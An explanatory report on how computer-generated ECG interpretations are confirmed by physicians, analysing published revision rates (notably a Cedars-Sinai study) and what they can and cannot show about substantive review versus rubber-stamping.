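# Measuring whether physicians really review computer ECG reports

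## How a computer ECG report is confirmed, and what would count as a real review

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, taken through electrodes on the skin. Physicians use it to diagnose abnormal rhythms, conduction faults, past and current heart attacks, and thickened heart muscle. In most hospitals, a computer program interprets the recording first and prints a few lines of findings within seconds. A physician later opens the report, edits it or leaves it unchanged, and signs it. The signed version goes into the patient's chart as the official reading.

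The physician's signature looks the same whether the physician studied the tracing or never looked at it. Hospitals rely on physician review to catch the program's mistakes, so it matters whether anyone can tell a real review from a signature alone. That depends partly on what the reporting software keeps and partly on how one defines a review.

### From electrodes to statements

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes, four on the limbs and six on the chest, to produce twelve "leads", each a view of the same heartbeat from a different angle. A normal beat produces a small bump called the P wave as the upper chambers of the heart (the atria) activate, then a tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex as the lower chambers activate, then a broader T wave as the lower chambers recover. Much of ECG reading is checking that these waves are all present, evenly spaced, and the right width, height and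 direction.

Marquette 12SL, a widely used program, dates from 1980. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) explains how it works. The program takes ten seconds of signal, normally at 500 samples a second. It gets eight leads directly from the electrodes and calculates the other four from them (lead III, for example, is lead II minus lead I). It uses all ten seconds of every lead, although the standard printed page shows only 2.5 seconds of each.

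The program first finds the beats. It filters the signal, sums it across all twelve leads, and registers a QRS complex wherever the sum crosses a threshold. An error here carries into every later step. The program then lines up the beats of the main type and takes the median voltage at each instant, which gives one clean "median" beat per lead. Using the median limits the effect of a single burst of noise. In GE Healthcare's example, the voltages 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 have an average of 26 but a median of 10. The program marks where each wave starts and stops on the median beat, then uses those marks to measure the intervals between waves and the width and height of each wave in each lead. It also returns to the full ten-second recording, subtracts the QRS complexes and T waves, and searches what remains for P waves.

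Fixed rules then turn the measurements into machine statements, the lines of interpretation on the report, starting with rhythm. For "normal sinus rhythm", the ordinary rhythm of a healthy heart, the rules require a P wave with a normal direction and a constant distance from the main beats, and an atrial rate of 60 to 100 a minute. A rate of 45 to 59 gives "sinus bradycardia" instead. The program tests for atrial fibrillation, in which the atria quiver and the pulse becomes irregular, only when no other named rhythm fits. A tracing passes this test, for example, if the gaps between beats vary without any pattern by more than 15% of their average and the program detects no regular atrial rhythm. An ordinary sinus rhythm could therefore be reported as atrial fibrillation if its P waves are too small to detect and some early beats make the spacing uneven.

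The rules for identifying an old heart attack (an infarct) in the front wall of the heart depend largely on the Q wave, a downward dip at the start of the QRS complex that can indicate dead muscle. In chest lead V3, a deep enough Q wave lasting more than 30 milliseconds yields "cannot rule out anterior infarction". More than 35 milliseconds can be enough for "possible anterior infarction", and more than 40 for "anterior infarction" with no qualifier. These thresholds are 5 milliseconds apart, which is two or three samples at 500 samples a second. A hospital can also turn on a setting that suppresses the two weaker statements, so that the same tracing produces a shorter report with less for the physician to cross out.

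Some errors start before the program runs. GE Healthcare names swapped chest electrodes as a common cause of false infarction reports. In these cases, the program can apply its rules correctly to a misleading signal.

GE Healthcare registered its 12SL program with the US Food and Drug Administration as a source of an initial interpretation, which the physician may then confirm, edit or delete. The company warns that "12SL analyses must be reviewed by a qualified physician." Its reasons are that accuracy figures are statistical, so outliers will occur, and that the program lacks the full clinical picture. It cites a study of 391,208 patients with heart attacks in which the first emergency ECG was normal in 30,759, or about 8%. Review cannot catch every heart attack, because a physician who confirms "normal ECG" for one of these patients may have read the tracing correctly.

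### From preliminary to confirmed

Suppose a nurse records an ECG on a patient with chest pain, and the machine prints "normal sinus rhythm" and "possible anterior infarction". The tracing and the text both go to an ECG management system, which stores tracings and queues them for physicians. Epiphany Healthcare's *Cardio Server 6.0* (2021), the manual for one such system, defines each status the report then passes through.

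The report arrives as "preliminary", which in this system means that nobody has yet linked the recording to a physician's order, regardless of whether anyone has read the tracing. Once someone matches the patient's name and number to an open order, the status becomes "unconfirmed", and the report is ready for interpretation. (Researchers use "preliminary report" more loosely, for the machine's text at any time before the signature.) The physician who opens the report sees the tracing, the machine statements in an editable box and, by default, the patient's previous ECG underneath. The physician can re-measure any interval with on-screen calipers, delete lines, type new ones, insert stock phrases or dictate.

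Then the physician confirms the report by clicking a check mark. The software applies an electronic signature with the date and time and changes the status to "confirmed". If the hospital has set it up to, the system also posts the result to the patient's electronic record. The physician's work on a tracing that already has a machine report is called an over-read. An optional version of the button also loads the next report in the queue, so the physician can read one after another.

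Other systems use different terms, such as "unsigned" and "signed" in Niagara Health's *ECG, Holter and Stress Testing*, a tip sheet for hospital staff. The sequence and the importance of its last step are much the same. At Massachusetts General Hospital, the ECG system sends confirmed ECGs to the hospital record as results, according to Mass General's *MUSE V9 System Summary CE Training*.

MUSE is GE's counterpart to Cardio Server. GE Healthcare's *MUSE NX Cardiology Information System XML Developer Guide* (2018) defines a confirmed test as one that a physician has "read and confirmed". The software can record that an account holder signed, but not whether that person read anything, so calling a test "confirmed" assumes that they did.

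The confirmation process still leaves useful traces, including the machine's original text, the final text, the signer's identity and a time stamp. MUSE stores the original and current diagnoses in separate data sections and can flag individual statements as deleted or as added by a user. In our example, an auditor could see that the physician deleted "possible anterior infarction" and left the rhythm unchanged. Archives of these paired texts can be very large. *Beyond Machine Interpretation* (Kwak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used more than two million ECGs that had both a machine and an expert reading. Some systems may also log views. The *MUSE CV information system software version 005e advanced security guide*, for an older release, lists the logging of all views and modifications of patient data. Such a log could at least show that someone opened a tracing.

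The signed report can differ from the cardiograph's original text even when the physician changed nothing. Cardio Server has an optional alert that inserts a line such as "ACUTE MI" above the interpretation when the machine's text contains certain statements, and an auditor comparing the two texts could mistake that line for a physician's edit. A confirmed report can also return to unconfirmed status for correction and then be signed again, so an auditor has to decide which signed version counts as final.

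An error the physician misses can also affect later reports. Cardio Server's optional comparison with earlier tracings uses the physician's confirmed statements from the previous ECG if they exist, and the machine's text otherwise. If the physician in our example wrongly confirms the infarct, the next comparison will use it as a physician's finding.

### A test for review

Suppose the program prints "normal sinus rhythm", the tracing does show sinus rhythm, and the physician signs the report unchanged. This outcome doesn't show whether the physician really reviewed it. That depends on what the physician would have done if the program had printed the same words for a tracing of atrial fibrillation. If the physician would probably have changed the report, the review was substantive, meaning that its result depended on the tracing. A physician who would have signed the report whatever the tracing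 showed was rubber-stamping.

This definition is based on what the review accomplishes, not on the physician's effort, so it can seem harsh. A conscientious physician may look hard at a subtle infarct, fail to recognise it and sign the report. Another may lean towards the right answer but defer to the computer's wrong one. This second failure is called automation bias, which means accepting the machine's answer when one's own reading would have been different and right. Both physicians made an effort, but neither review would have protected the patient from that kind of error, which is the purpose of the second reading. A hospital that wants to fix the problem still needs to know which failure it has, because the remedies differ (training for the first, perhaps hiding the computer's text for the second).

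Review also comes in degrees. A two-second look might be enough to notice that a grossly irregular rhythm is labeled "sinus", but not that a Q wave is a few milliseconds too wide. A physician who confirms a report can therefore have reviewed the rhythm without really checking for infarction. Omissions are probably harder for a hurried reader to catch than false alarms, because a false alarm appears on the report, while the physician has to notice a missed finding unprompted.

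When a computer ECG report is correct, an unchanged final text doesn't show whether a physician reviewed it. One physician might check the P waves, measure an interval with the calipers, compare the tracing with last year's, and agree with every statement in the report. Another might click the check mark immediately. The first has nothing to correct, so both leave the original text unchanged, with a name and a time beside it.

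A changed report is better evidence of review than an unchanged one, but a physician can change a report without consulting the tracing. For example, a physician who dislikes the phrase "cannot rule out anterior infarction" might delete it wherever it appears, which would not count as review under the definition above. It helps to separate material revisions, which alter a diagnosis or could alter care, from changes of wording, but habitually deleting an infarct statement would still look like a material revision.

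### One rate, three unknowns

No one can tell from a single report how the physician would have handled it if the machine's reading had been different. Across a large number of reports, this is easier to study, because some machine reports are wrong and how physicians handle those is a natural test. However, the easiest thing to count is the revision rate, which is instead the share of all machine reports whose text differs after confirmation. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, reported a rate of 31.3% in one large archive, counting any textual difference.

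Four quantities are involved:

- R is the revision rate.
- e is the machine error rate, the share of machine reports containing an error that a competent reviewer should change.
- s is the correction rate, the share of those erroneous reports that the reviewer corrects.
- f is the unneeded edit rate, the share of correct machine reports that the reviewer changes anyway.

A changed report is either a wrong one that the reviewer corrected or a right one that the reviewer altered regardless. Wrong reports make up a fraction e of the total, and the reviewer corrects a fraction s of them, which contributes e·s. Right reports make up the remaining 1 − e, and the reviewer changes a fraction f of them. Therefore

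R = e·s + (1 − e)·f

The equation assumes that any edit to a wrong report fixes it. But someone may tidy the wording without correcting the error, which would raise R but not s.

Of the four, s comes closest to measuring substantive review, and R alone gives very little information about it. In an invented example, two hospitals each have 1,000 machine reports and a revision rate of 18%.

| | Case A | Case B |
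|---|---|---|
| Wrong machine reports | 200 (e = 20%) | 400 (e = 40%) |
| Wrong reports corrected | 170 (s = 85%) | 160 (s = 40%) |
| Right reports reworded | 10 of 800 (f = 1.25%) | 20 of 600 (f = 3.3%) |
| Total reports changed | 180 (R = 18%) | 180 (R = 18%) |
| Errors that pass | 30 | 240 |

Physicians catch most of the program's errors in case A but miss more than they catch in case B, where eight times as many errors reach patients' charts. An administrator who saw only the revision rate would conclude that the two groups review equally well. Physicians could even reach the same 18% rate without correcting any errors. If 200 of 1,000 reports were wrong, they could leave all 200 unchanged and reword 180 of the 800 correct ones.

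R becomes informative once e is known. A reviewer can't correct more reports than they change, so the share of reports that keep their errors is at least e − R. In case B that minimum is 40% minus 18%, or 220 reports in 1,000. The true figure is 240, because 20 of the 180 changes were made to reports that were already right. In case A the minimum is 20. A revision rate far below the error rate is therefore strong evidence that errors are getting through, but a high revision rate doesn't show that they are being caught, since the edits may have been made to reports that were already right.

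In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025), researchers checked automatic interpretations against their own analysis of ECGs from 526 patients and judged about 39% of them incorrect, so the error rate in case B is plausible. Chiu and colleagues' 31.3% can't be subtracted from that 39%, because the patients were different and a textual difference is not the same as a misreading. To use the bound, a hospital needs e for the same reports from which it counted R. The physicians' edits don't reveal e, because an error they missed looks the same as a correct report. Someone has to read those tracings again, ideally without seeing the machine's report or the first physician's.

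## How often physicians change the machine's report

The most detailed count of physicians' edits comes from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Chiu and colleagues collected resting ECGs from 2011 to 2023 from its clinics, wards, operating rooms and emergency department, and compared the text GE's 12SL program wrote with the text a physician finalized. Their final sample contained 159,630 reports and 104 physicians. The two texts differed in 49,889 reports, a revision rate of 31.3%.

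The 31.3% is the share of reports whose text was changed in any way, whether by replacing "sinus rhythm" with "atrial fibrillation" or by spelling out an abbreviation. Physicians at Cedars-Sinai typed their corrections as free text, which probably produced more harmless differences than picking statements from a menu would have.

### Whose reports the rate covers

Cedars-Sinai recorded 769,088 resting ECGs in those years, so the sample is about a fifth of the total. Chiu and colleagues narrowed it down in several steps, and each could have changed the rate.

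The count of physicians' edits left out reports that no physician had reviewed. This was necessary, but counting those reports as unchanged would have lowered the rate. The sample presumably still includes reports that someone signed without looking.

Chiu and colleagues also left out physicians with extremely high rates of change, such as those who altered more than 95% of their reports, which lowers the overall rate. This is reasonable, because someone who alters nearly everything probably has a habit, such as retyping the text in a preferred style, that has little to do with the machine's mistakes. But they describe no similar exclusion for extremely low rates. A physician who changed 1% of reports would stay in, and such physicians are more interesting to anyone worried about rubber-stamping. Several of them could be among the 104 physicians, and a reader couldn't tell from the average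 of 31.3%.

A small number of physicians did the vast majority of the reading, and eight of them had totals more than three standard deviations above the average. Chiu and colleagues took a random 10,000 reports from each of the eight. Those 80,000 reports make up half of the sample, and the other 96 physicians supplied the remaining 79,630. The eight did a larger share of the hospital's actual reading than of the sample, so the sample gives their habits too little weight.

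How much this matters depends on how much the two groups differed in how often they changed reports. Suppose the eight changed 25% of their reports and the other 96 changed 37.6%. The rate in the sample would then be 31.3%, as published. If the eight signed 85% of the hospital's reports, the rate for the whole hospital would be about 27%. It would be about 36% if the two groups' rates were swapped. These inputs are invented, but they show that the hospital's rate could be several percentage points above or below the published one.

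The sample is also uneven over time. More than half of the reports date from 2011–12 or 2023. Physicians changed 42.2% of reports in 2011–12 and 18.4% in 2023, so the overall figure averages very different rates.

### Which statements physicians added and deleted

Chiu and colleagues listed 69 ECG terms in nine categories and checked whether each appeared in a report before and after the physician's review. Physicians most often added "prolonged QT interval" (2,565 reports). The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and a long one can precede a dangerous rhythm. The next most common additions were "electronic ventricular pacemaker" (1,826), for tracings in which an implanted device drives the lower chambers, and "sinus rhythm" (1,619). Physicians most often deleted "inferior infarct" (1,925), "anterior infarct" (1,371) and, again, "sinus rhythm" (1,245).

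The table below gives the counts for all nine categories. The counts cover only changed reports, and a report with two terms from one category counts twice.

| Category of statement | In the machine's text | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm | 25,363 | 1,245 (4.9%) | 1,619 |
| Measurements and patterns | 18,199 | 3,979 (21.9%) | 4,721 |
| Abnormal rhythms | 17,555 | 4,971 (28.3%) | 6,589 |
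| Premature beats | 7,181 | 2,522 (35.1%) | 1,158 |
| Conduction disorders | 16,230 | 3,972 (24.5%) | 2,183 |
| Ischaemia (poor blood supply, including infarcts) | 18,499 | 7,290 (39.4%) | 869 |
| Enlarged or thickened chambers | 8,748 | 1,696 (19.4%) | 1,446 |
| Pacemakers | 1,133 | 659 (58.2%) | 2,195 |
| Specific disease patterns | 1,813 | 682 (37.6%) | 69 |

Physicians deleted about eight ischaemia statements for every one they added. Chiu and colleagues take the deletions as a sign that the program often overcalls these findings, which is plausible because "cannot rule out anterior infarction" differs little from no statement. But the ratio would also be lopsided if reviewers overlooked more of the program's omissions than of its false alarms.

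A Japanese task force found a milder imbalance when it looked for both false diagnoses and missed ones. In *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021) sorted 1,108 inappropriate machine diagnoses from medical check-ups. Falsely diagnosed infarction made up 29.3% of them, about twice the 13.6% that were overlooked changes in the ST segment and T wave (the part of the beat where poor blood supply often shows). The machines and patients differed from those at Cedars-Sinai, so the comparison is loose. The result fits with the idea that programs overcall infarction, but reviewers at Cedars-Sinai may also have let some omissions through.

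By contrast, among the reports physicians changed, the number with "electronic ventricular pacemaker" rose from 446 to 2,036 after review, so the program had evidently missed most of the paced tracings in this group. Physicians also deleted "suspect unspecified pacemaker failure" from 139 reports, 90.3% of those in the group that contained it.

Chiu and colleagues suspect that the program under-reports long QT intervals, possibly because it suppresses the statement when the tracing has other abnormalities. They cite an earlier paper on such limitations, Garg and Lehmann's *Prolonged QT interval diagnosis suppression by a widely used computerized ECG analysis system* (2013). When the program suppresses the diagnosis, it may still have measured a long interval and printed the number. A physician can then add the diagnosis from the printed number without measuring the tracing. The 2,565 additions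 are therefore good evidence that physicians read the page, but somewhat weaker evidence that they studied the waves.

### What "44.6% deleted" refers to

The counts don't support the conclusion, which the abstract implies, that physicians reject almost half of the program's anterior infarcts. The abstract gives deletion rates of 32.0% for "inferior infarct" and 44.6% for "anterior infarct", and describes them as shares of the automated reports with these terms.

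The researchers' term counts cover only the 49,889 changed reports, not all 159,630. For "sinus rhythm", they list 25,363 reports that had the term before review and 24,526 that didn't, which add up to 49,889. "Measurements and patterns" has nine terms, and its two counts add up to 449,001, which is nine times 49,889. All nine categories fit this pattern, and the methods section also places the term analysis within the modified group.

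The percentages therefore leave out every report in which the program wrote "anterior infarct" and the physician signed it unchanged. Physicians deleted the term from 1,371 reports, which was 44.6% of the changed reports that contained it, so about 3,070 changed reports must have contained it. If the term was equally common in unchanged reports, about 6,760 of those contained it, and physicians deleted about 14% of the program's anterior infarcts overall. If it was half as common there, they deleted about 21%. The second assumption is probably closer, because an infarct statement is something a physician can object to. Either way, physicians accepted many more of these statements than a reader would conclude from the abstract.

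The percentage for additions is also lower when all reports are counted. Physicians added "prolonged QT interval" to 5.6% of the changed reports that had lacked the term, which is the figure given in the abstract. These 2,565 additions are 1.6% of all 159,630 reports.

### Whether the edits follow the tracing

The tracings behind changed reports differed slightly from those behind unchanged ones. The average heart rate was 86 beats a minute in the changed group and 80 in the unchanged group. The QRS complex lasted 102 milliseconds on average, against 97, and the QT interval, corrected for heart rate, lasted 460 against 451. Fast rhythms hide P waves, and wide QRS complexes accompany conduction faults and pacing, so one would expect the program to make more errors on such tracings. The differences suggest that reviewers were responding to what the tracing showed rather than editing out of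 habit alone.

However, a physician who never looked at the waves and only deleted phrases they disliked would also edit abnormal tracings more often, because the program writes more statements, and odder ones, about those tracings. The averages can't rule out this explanation. They are also close together compared with the spread within each group (the standard deviations for heart rate are 28 and 21), and in a sample this large even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

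Additions are harder to explain unless the physician looked at the tracing. A physician who types "electronic ventricular pacemaker" under a machine report that mentions no pacemaker has probably seen the pacing on the tracing, or at least knows the patient or has read an earlier report. The 1,826 reports with this addition are probably the clearest sign in the archive that physicians really reviewed some reports, but they don't show whether anyone reviewed the 109,741 reports that nobody changed.

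Physicians changed similar shares of reports from general wards (32.1%) and intensive care (33.8%), although intensive care patients presumably have more abnormal tracings. This is weak evidence against the idea that edits closely follow the program's mistakes.

Physicians changed 32.0% of reports on ECGs performed during off-hours (26,804 of 83,653) and 30.4% of the rest (23,085 of 75,977). These rates are calculated from the counts behind Chiu and colleagues' statement that changes were slightly more frequent during off-hours, "54% vs. 52%". Those published percentages are the shares of changed and unchanged reports that came from off-hours ECGs, not revision rates. Weekends differ from weekdays by about as much (32.7% against 30.9%). The times refer to when someone recorded the ECG, and a physician may read a 3 a.m. tracing later that morning, so a gap of under two points can't show that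 tired physicians review differently. Patients who need an ECG at night may just be sicker.

### Differences between physicians

Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. Chiu and colleagues compare the most senior group with the least experienced and suggest that experience may bring "greater scrutiny or confidence in overriding the algorithm". The most senior group's rate was 3.7 percentage points higher than the least experienced group's, but 13 points lower than that of the group with 16 to 23 years. Greater scrutiny with seniority wouldn't by itself explain that drop.

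A simpler possibility is that a few individuals cause the differences. Eight people account for half of the sample. In a group with 40,000 reports, one of them would account for a quarter. If that person changed 80% of reports while the rest of the group changed 30%, the group's rate would be 42.5%. The groups may also have read ECGs in different years, and the hospital's rate of changes fell a great deal between 2011 and 2023.

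In the reports they changed, the eight busiest readers deleted 76.0% of the program's pacemaker statements, compared with 51.3% for the other physicians. But both groups added "prolonged QT interval" more than any other term, and both had "inferior infarct" among their three most common deletions. Personal style is unlikely to produce this much agreement, so the most common edits probably reflect real weaknesses of the program.

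How often physicians change reports doesn't show who reviews them better, because a high rate can reflect needless rewording as well as corrected errors. A fair comparison of two physicians also requires that they read similar tracings.

### Rhythm statements in New York

*Diagnostic performance of a computer-based ECG rhythm algorithm* (Poon, Okin and Kligfield, *Journal of Electrocardiology*, July 2005) reported a much lower figure with software from the same manufacturer. The computer's rhythm statement needed revision in 565 (13.2%) of 4,297 consecutive recordings at a university hospital, NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell.

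One of two experienced cardiologists checked each recording. If that cardiologist disagreed with the computer about the rhythm, the other also reviewed the tracing and the two reached a consensus. This research procedure screens out most unneeded edits, so the 13.2% includes little of the rewording that inflates the Cedars-Sinai rate. But if the first cardiologist accepted a wrong rhythm statement, the second never saw it, so the true error rate could be somewhat higher than 13.2%.

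Patients with pacemakers accounted for 8% of the recordings but 45.7% of the errors, according to the hospital's press release (NewYork-Presbyterian (2005)). The computer's interpretation needed revision for 258 of the 343 patients with pacemakers, or three quarters, compared with 307 of the 3,954 others, or 7.8%. Kligfield said in the release that modern pacemakers give off a signal so small and brief that the equipment often fails to recognise it, and that the manufacturer was redesigning the hardware and software. The additions at Cedars-Sinai suggest that the problem persisted into the 2010s.

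A hospital's revision rate therefore depends heavily on who its patients are. If 16% of the recordings had come from pacemaker patients instead of 8%, the rate would have been almost 19%, even with the same program and the same two cardiologists.

According to the release, the computer also labeled 10% of abnormal primary rhythms, including atrial fibrillation, as normal. These are the errors a hurried reviewer could most easily sign off on, because the report looks reassuring.

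Physicians at Cedars-Sinai changed reports more than twice as often as the Weill Cornell cardiologists did, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Chiu and colleagues counted edits of every kind and the Weill Cornell team counted only changes to rhythm. For a rough comparison on rhythm alone, the Cedars-Sinai additions and deletions of sinus rhythm, abnormal rhythms and pacemaker terms total 17,278. Even if each had occurred in a different report, they would affect only 10.8% of the sample. The real share must be lower, because replacing one rhythm with another counts as both a deletion and an addition. So the routine readers at Cedars-Sinai probably edited the rhythm findings in a smaller share of reports than the research readers at Weill Cornell did.

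That could mean the program had improved, the Los Angeles patients had simpler rhythms, or routine readers let more errors pass. The list of 69 terms may also miss some rhythm edits. In *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, Shah and Rubin (2007) compared the computer with two expert over-readers on 2,112 randomly selected ECGs. The computer got the rhythm wrong in 254 (12.0%), which is close to the New York result.

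### Healthier patients and "normal" reports

Physicians change far fewer reports where most people are well. The 1,108 inappropriate diagnoses that Katoh and colleagues sorted came from 50,000 consecutive over-read ECGs at medical check-ups, a rate of 2.2%. At such a clinic, a physician who signed every report unread would change none and be right about 98% of the time, while a conscientious colleague would change about 2%. That difference in change rates is so small that a few wording edits could hide it.

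Cardiologists in hospitals also rarely disagree with reports that the machine calls normal. In *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department Triage*, cardiologists disagreed with 74 of 2,275 such reports from the 12SL program, or 3.3%. They upgraded 35 of these from "otherwise normal" to "borderline" or "abnormal". None of the 74 turned out to show the type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment to reopen an artery, so few of these disagreements were probably urgent.

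Smith (2022), in *Are Computer ECG Reads Better Than Emergency Physicians?*, summarised another such study of 989 adults whose ECGs the computer had called normal. The final cardiology reading differed in a clinically significant way for 60 of them, or 6.1%. A stricter definition would normally produce a lower rate, but here the rate was almost twice as high. The patients, the cardiologists or their standard for significance must have differed, and any of these can evidently matter as much as the program does.

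At the other extreme, *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* reports an error rate of about 39%. Of the misread tracings, 58% had a missed finding and 57% had a false one, so at least 15% had both. Researchers who analyse each tracing precisely will find more to object to than a physician with a queue to finish, and some of what they find may not matter to the patient.

### Wording and substance

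Few researchers have tried to separate important edits from unimportant ones. Kashou, Mulpuru and colleagues (2021) did so for 500 randomly selected ECGs from the Mayo Clinic in *An artificial intelligence–enabled ECG algorithm for comprehensive ECG interpretation*. They set out to test a new AI program, but they also graded the 12SL reports and the final reports that cardiologists had completed in ordinary practice.

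Three electrophysiologists (cardiologists who specialise in heart rhythm) graded the interpretations without knowing the source of each. They rated a report "ideal" if it needed no changes, "acceptable" if it needed only minor or clinically insignificant ones, and "unacceptable" if it contained errors that required revision. Writing "borderline left atrial enlargement" when the enlargement was clear counted as a minor error, while writing "bundle branch block" without specifying that it was the right branch counted as a major one.

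On average, the graders considered 63.9% of the 12SL reports ideal. They wanted minor edits in 22.7% and major edits in 13.5%. They also wanted minor edits in 19.5% of the final reports and major edits in 6.0%.

The division between major and minor errors is less firm than these averages imply, since one grader found major errors in 9.4% of the 12SL reports and another in 16.6%. The graders' agreement on whether a report was clinically acceptable was 0.50 for machine reports and only 0.22 for final reports, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The graders also lacked the clinical information that the original cardiologists had, so some of the "errors" in final reports may have been sound judgments based on that information.

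There is also a bias in the other direction. In 205 of the 500 cases, the 12SL program, the AI program and the cardiologist had produced identical interpretations, and the researchers counted these as ideal without showing them to the graders. Because the AI program was trained on the clinic's past interpretations, an error that the 12SL program often makes and cardiologists often accept could appear in all three versions and be counted as ideal.

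Unlike Kashou and colleagues, who measured which edits a report needed, Chiu and colleagues counted the edits physicians made. They didn't grade the edits, but their category counts are a rough indication of how many were about diagnoses. Across all nine categories, physicians made 20,849 additions and 27,016 deletions. The total, 47,865, is 2,024 fewer than the number of changed reports, so at least that many reports changed without gaining or losing any of the 69 terms.

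The real number is probably far higher, because corrections often come in pairs. If reports with any such change had two on average, only about 24,000 reports, or 15% of the sample, gained or lost a listed term. The other 26,000 changed reports would have differed in some other way, perhaps in a qualifier like "possible", a comparison with an earlier ECG, a finding outside the list, or phrasing. Some of those edits could matter to a patient, but even with a revision rate of 31.3%, it's possible that only half of the revised reports, or fewer, were changed materially.

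A larger count may be feasible, since the archive Kwak and colleagues used is over ten times the size of the Cedars-Sinai sample. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as a revision, which each existing study has defined differently.

| Source | Tracings | Who read them | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | 159,630 hospital and clinic reports | 104 physicians in routine practice | Any difference in the text | 31.3% |
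| Poon and colleagues | 4,297 consecutive hospital recordings | Two cardiologists, with consensus on disagreements | Rhythm statement needed revision | 13.2% (7.8% without pacemakers) |
| Shah and Rubin | 2,112 randomly selected ECGs | Two expert over-readers | Wrong rhythm | 12.0% |
| Kashou and colleagues | 500 randomly selected Mayo Clinic ECGs | Three electrophysiologists, unaware of each report's origin | Machine report needed edits | 22.7% minor, 13.5% major |
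| Katoh and colleagues | 50,000 consecutive check-up ECGs | Over-readers at medical check-ups | Inappropriate machine diagnosis | 2.2% |
| *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG in Emergency Department Triage* | 2,275 emergency ECGs that the machine called normal or otherwise normal | Cardiologists | Disagreement with the machine's overall verdict | 3.3% |
| Study summarised by Smith | 989 ECGs that the machine called normal | Cardiologists, in the final reading | Clinically significant difference | 6.1% |
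| *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* | ECGs from 526 patients | Researchers | Any missed or false finding | About 39% |

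## Why physicians changed fewer reports as programs were updated

Physicians at Cedars-Sinai changed 42.2% of the machine's reports in 2011–12 but only 18.4% in 2023. The hospital moved to newer versions of the 12SL program over the same years. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the program may have improved and left physicians less to correct. This may explain part of the fall, but their own counts show that it can't easily explain all of it.

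| Period | Reports in the sample | Revision rate | 12SL versions that wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 49,185 | 42.2% | 20 (62%), 21 (27%), 19 (10%) |
| 2013–14 | 13,110 | 30.9% | 22 (44%), 20 (38%), 21 (18%) |
| 2015–16 | 9,600 | 47.6% | 22 (88%), 20 (10%), 21 (2%) |
| 2017–18 | 10,838 | 39.4% | 22 (72%), 20 (16%), 21 (13%) |
| 2019–20 | 11,973 | 21.7% | 22 (65%), 23 (14%), 20 (13%), 21 (8%) |
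| 2021–22 | 23,343 | 25.6% | 23 (51%), 22 (49%) |
| 2023 | 41,572 | 18.4% | 23 (98%), 22 (2%) |

The best evidence that the program improved comes from version 23, which wrote 40,690 of the 41,572 reports in 2023. Physicians changed about 7,662 of all the reports that year. The rate for version 23 was therefore between about 16.7%, if they changed all 882 reports from older versions, and 18.8%, if they changed none of those. Both figures are less than half the rate for the older versions in 2011–12.

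The years in between fit the explanation less well. Version 22 took over between 2011–12 and 2015–16, yet the revision rate rose from 42.2% to 47.6%. The rate rose again between 2019–20 and 2021–22, as version 23's share of reports grew from 14% to 51%. Most of the long-term fall also came too early for version 23 to have caused it. The rate fell 23.8 percentage points between 2011–12 and 2023, but it was already down 20.5 points in 2019–20, when version 23 produced only one report in seven.

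### The same version, a lower rate

Version 22 was in heavy use for years, so looking at it alone would hold the program roughly constant. Chiu and colleagues' table gives a revision rate for each period but not for each version within a period. It's still possible to put limits on version 22's rate.

In 2015–16, physicians changed 47.57% of 9,600 reports, which is 4,567. Version 22 wrote 8,489 of the 9,600, and other versions wrote the remaining 1,111. Version 22's rate is lowest if physicians changed every one of those 1,111:

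4,567 − 1,111 = 3,456, and 3,456 ÷ 8,489 = 40.7%

In 2019–20, physicians changed 21.72% of 11,973 reports, or about 2,600. Version 22 wrote 7,784 of the 11,973. Its rate is highest if every changed report came from version 22:

2,600 ÷ 7,784 = 33.4%

Physicians changed at least 40.7% of version 22's reports in 2015–16 and at most 33.4% in 2019–20, whatever they did with the other versions' reports. The rate therefore fell by at least 7 points. The true drop was almost certainly larger, because a drop that small would mean physicians changed every report from the other versions in the first period and none of the 4,189 in the second. If version 22's rate was close to the overall rate in both periods, it fell from about 48% to about 22%.

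Pooling versions 20, 21 and 22 gives a tighter result. In 2017–18, these versions produced every report in the sample, and physicians changed 39.4% of them. In 2019–20, they produced 10,251 reports. Physicians changed at most 2,600 of these (25.4%), and that many only if they changed none of version 23's reports. The rate therefore fell by at least 14 percentage points. Version 22's share of the pooled reports rose only from 72% to 76%, which could explain at most about 4 of those points.

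Something other than the program version must have changed, but that change could still have been technical. Hospitals can change the program's settings, such as the option that suppresses the two weaker infarct statements. A new recording cart could also send a cleaner signal to the same version of the program. Chiu and colleagues don't report which settings or hardware were used each year.

### Three routes to the same fall

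The rate R = e·s + (1 − e)·f fell from 47.6% in 2015–16 to 21.7% in 2019–20. A change in the machine error rate (e), the correction rate (s) or the unneeded edit rate (f) can produce this drop. The numbers below are invented, and each row changes one quantity while holding the other two about constant.

| What changed (per 1,000 reports) | Wrong reports | Wrong reports corrected | Right reports changed | Total changed | Errors that pass |
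|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer machine errors (lower e) | 474 → 186 | 450 → 177 | 26 → 40 | 476 → 217 | 24 → 9 |
| Fewer errors corrected (lower s) | 300 → 300 | 290 → 31 | 186 → 186 | 476 → 217 | 10 → 269 |
| Fewer unneeded edits (lower f) | 300 → 300 | 210 → 210 | 266 → 7 | 476 → 217 | 90 → 90 |

An administrator would see the same revision rates in all three cases. Patients would be safer in the first, much less safe in the second and no better or worse off in the third.

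The equation also limits how much of the drop in R each explanation can account for alone. If only e changed, it had to fall by at least 26 points, because removing one error removes at most one edit. A fall that large seems unlikely for a program whose version number mostly stayed the same. If only s changed, at least 26% of reports must have contained errors to begin with, because physicians can only stop correcting errors that exist. At the 13.5% rate of major errors that Kashou and colleagues found in 12SL reports, even going from correcting every error to correcting none would lower R by only 13.5 points.

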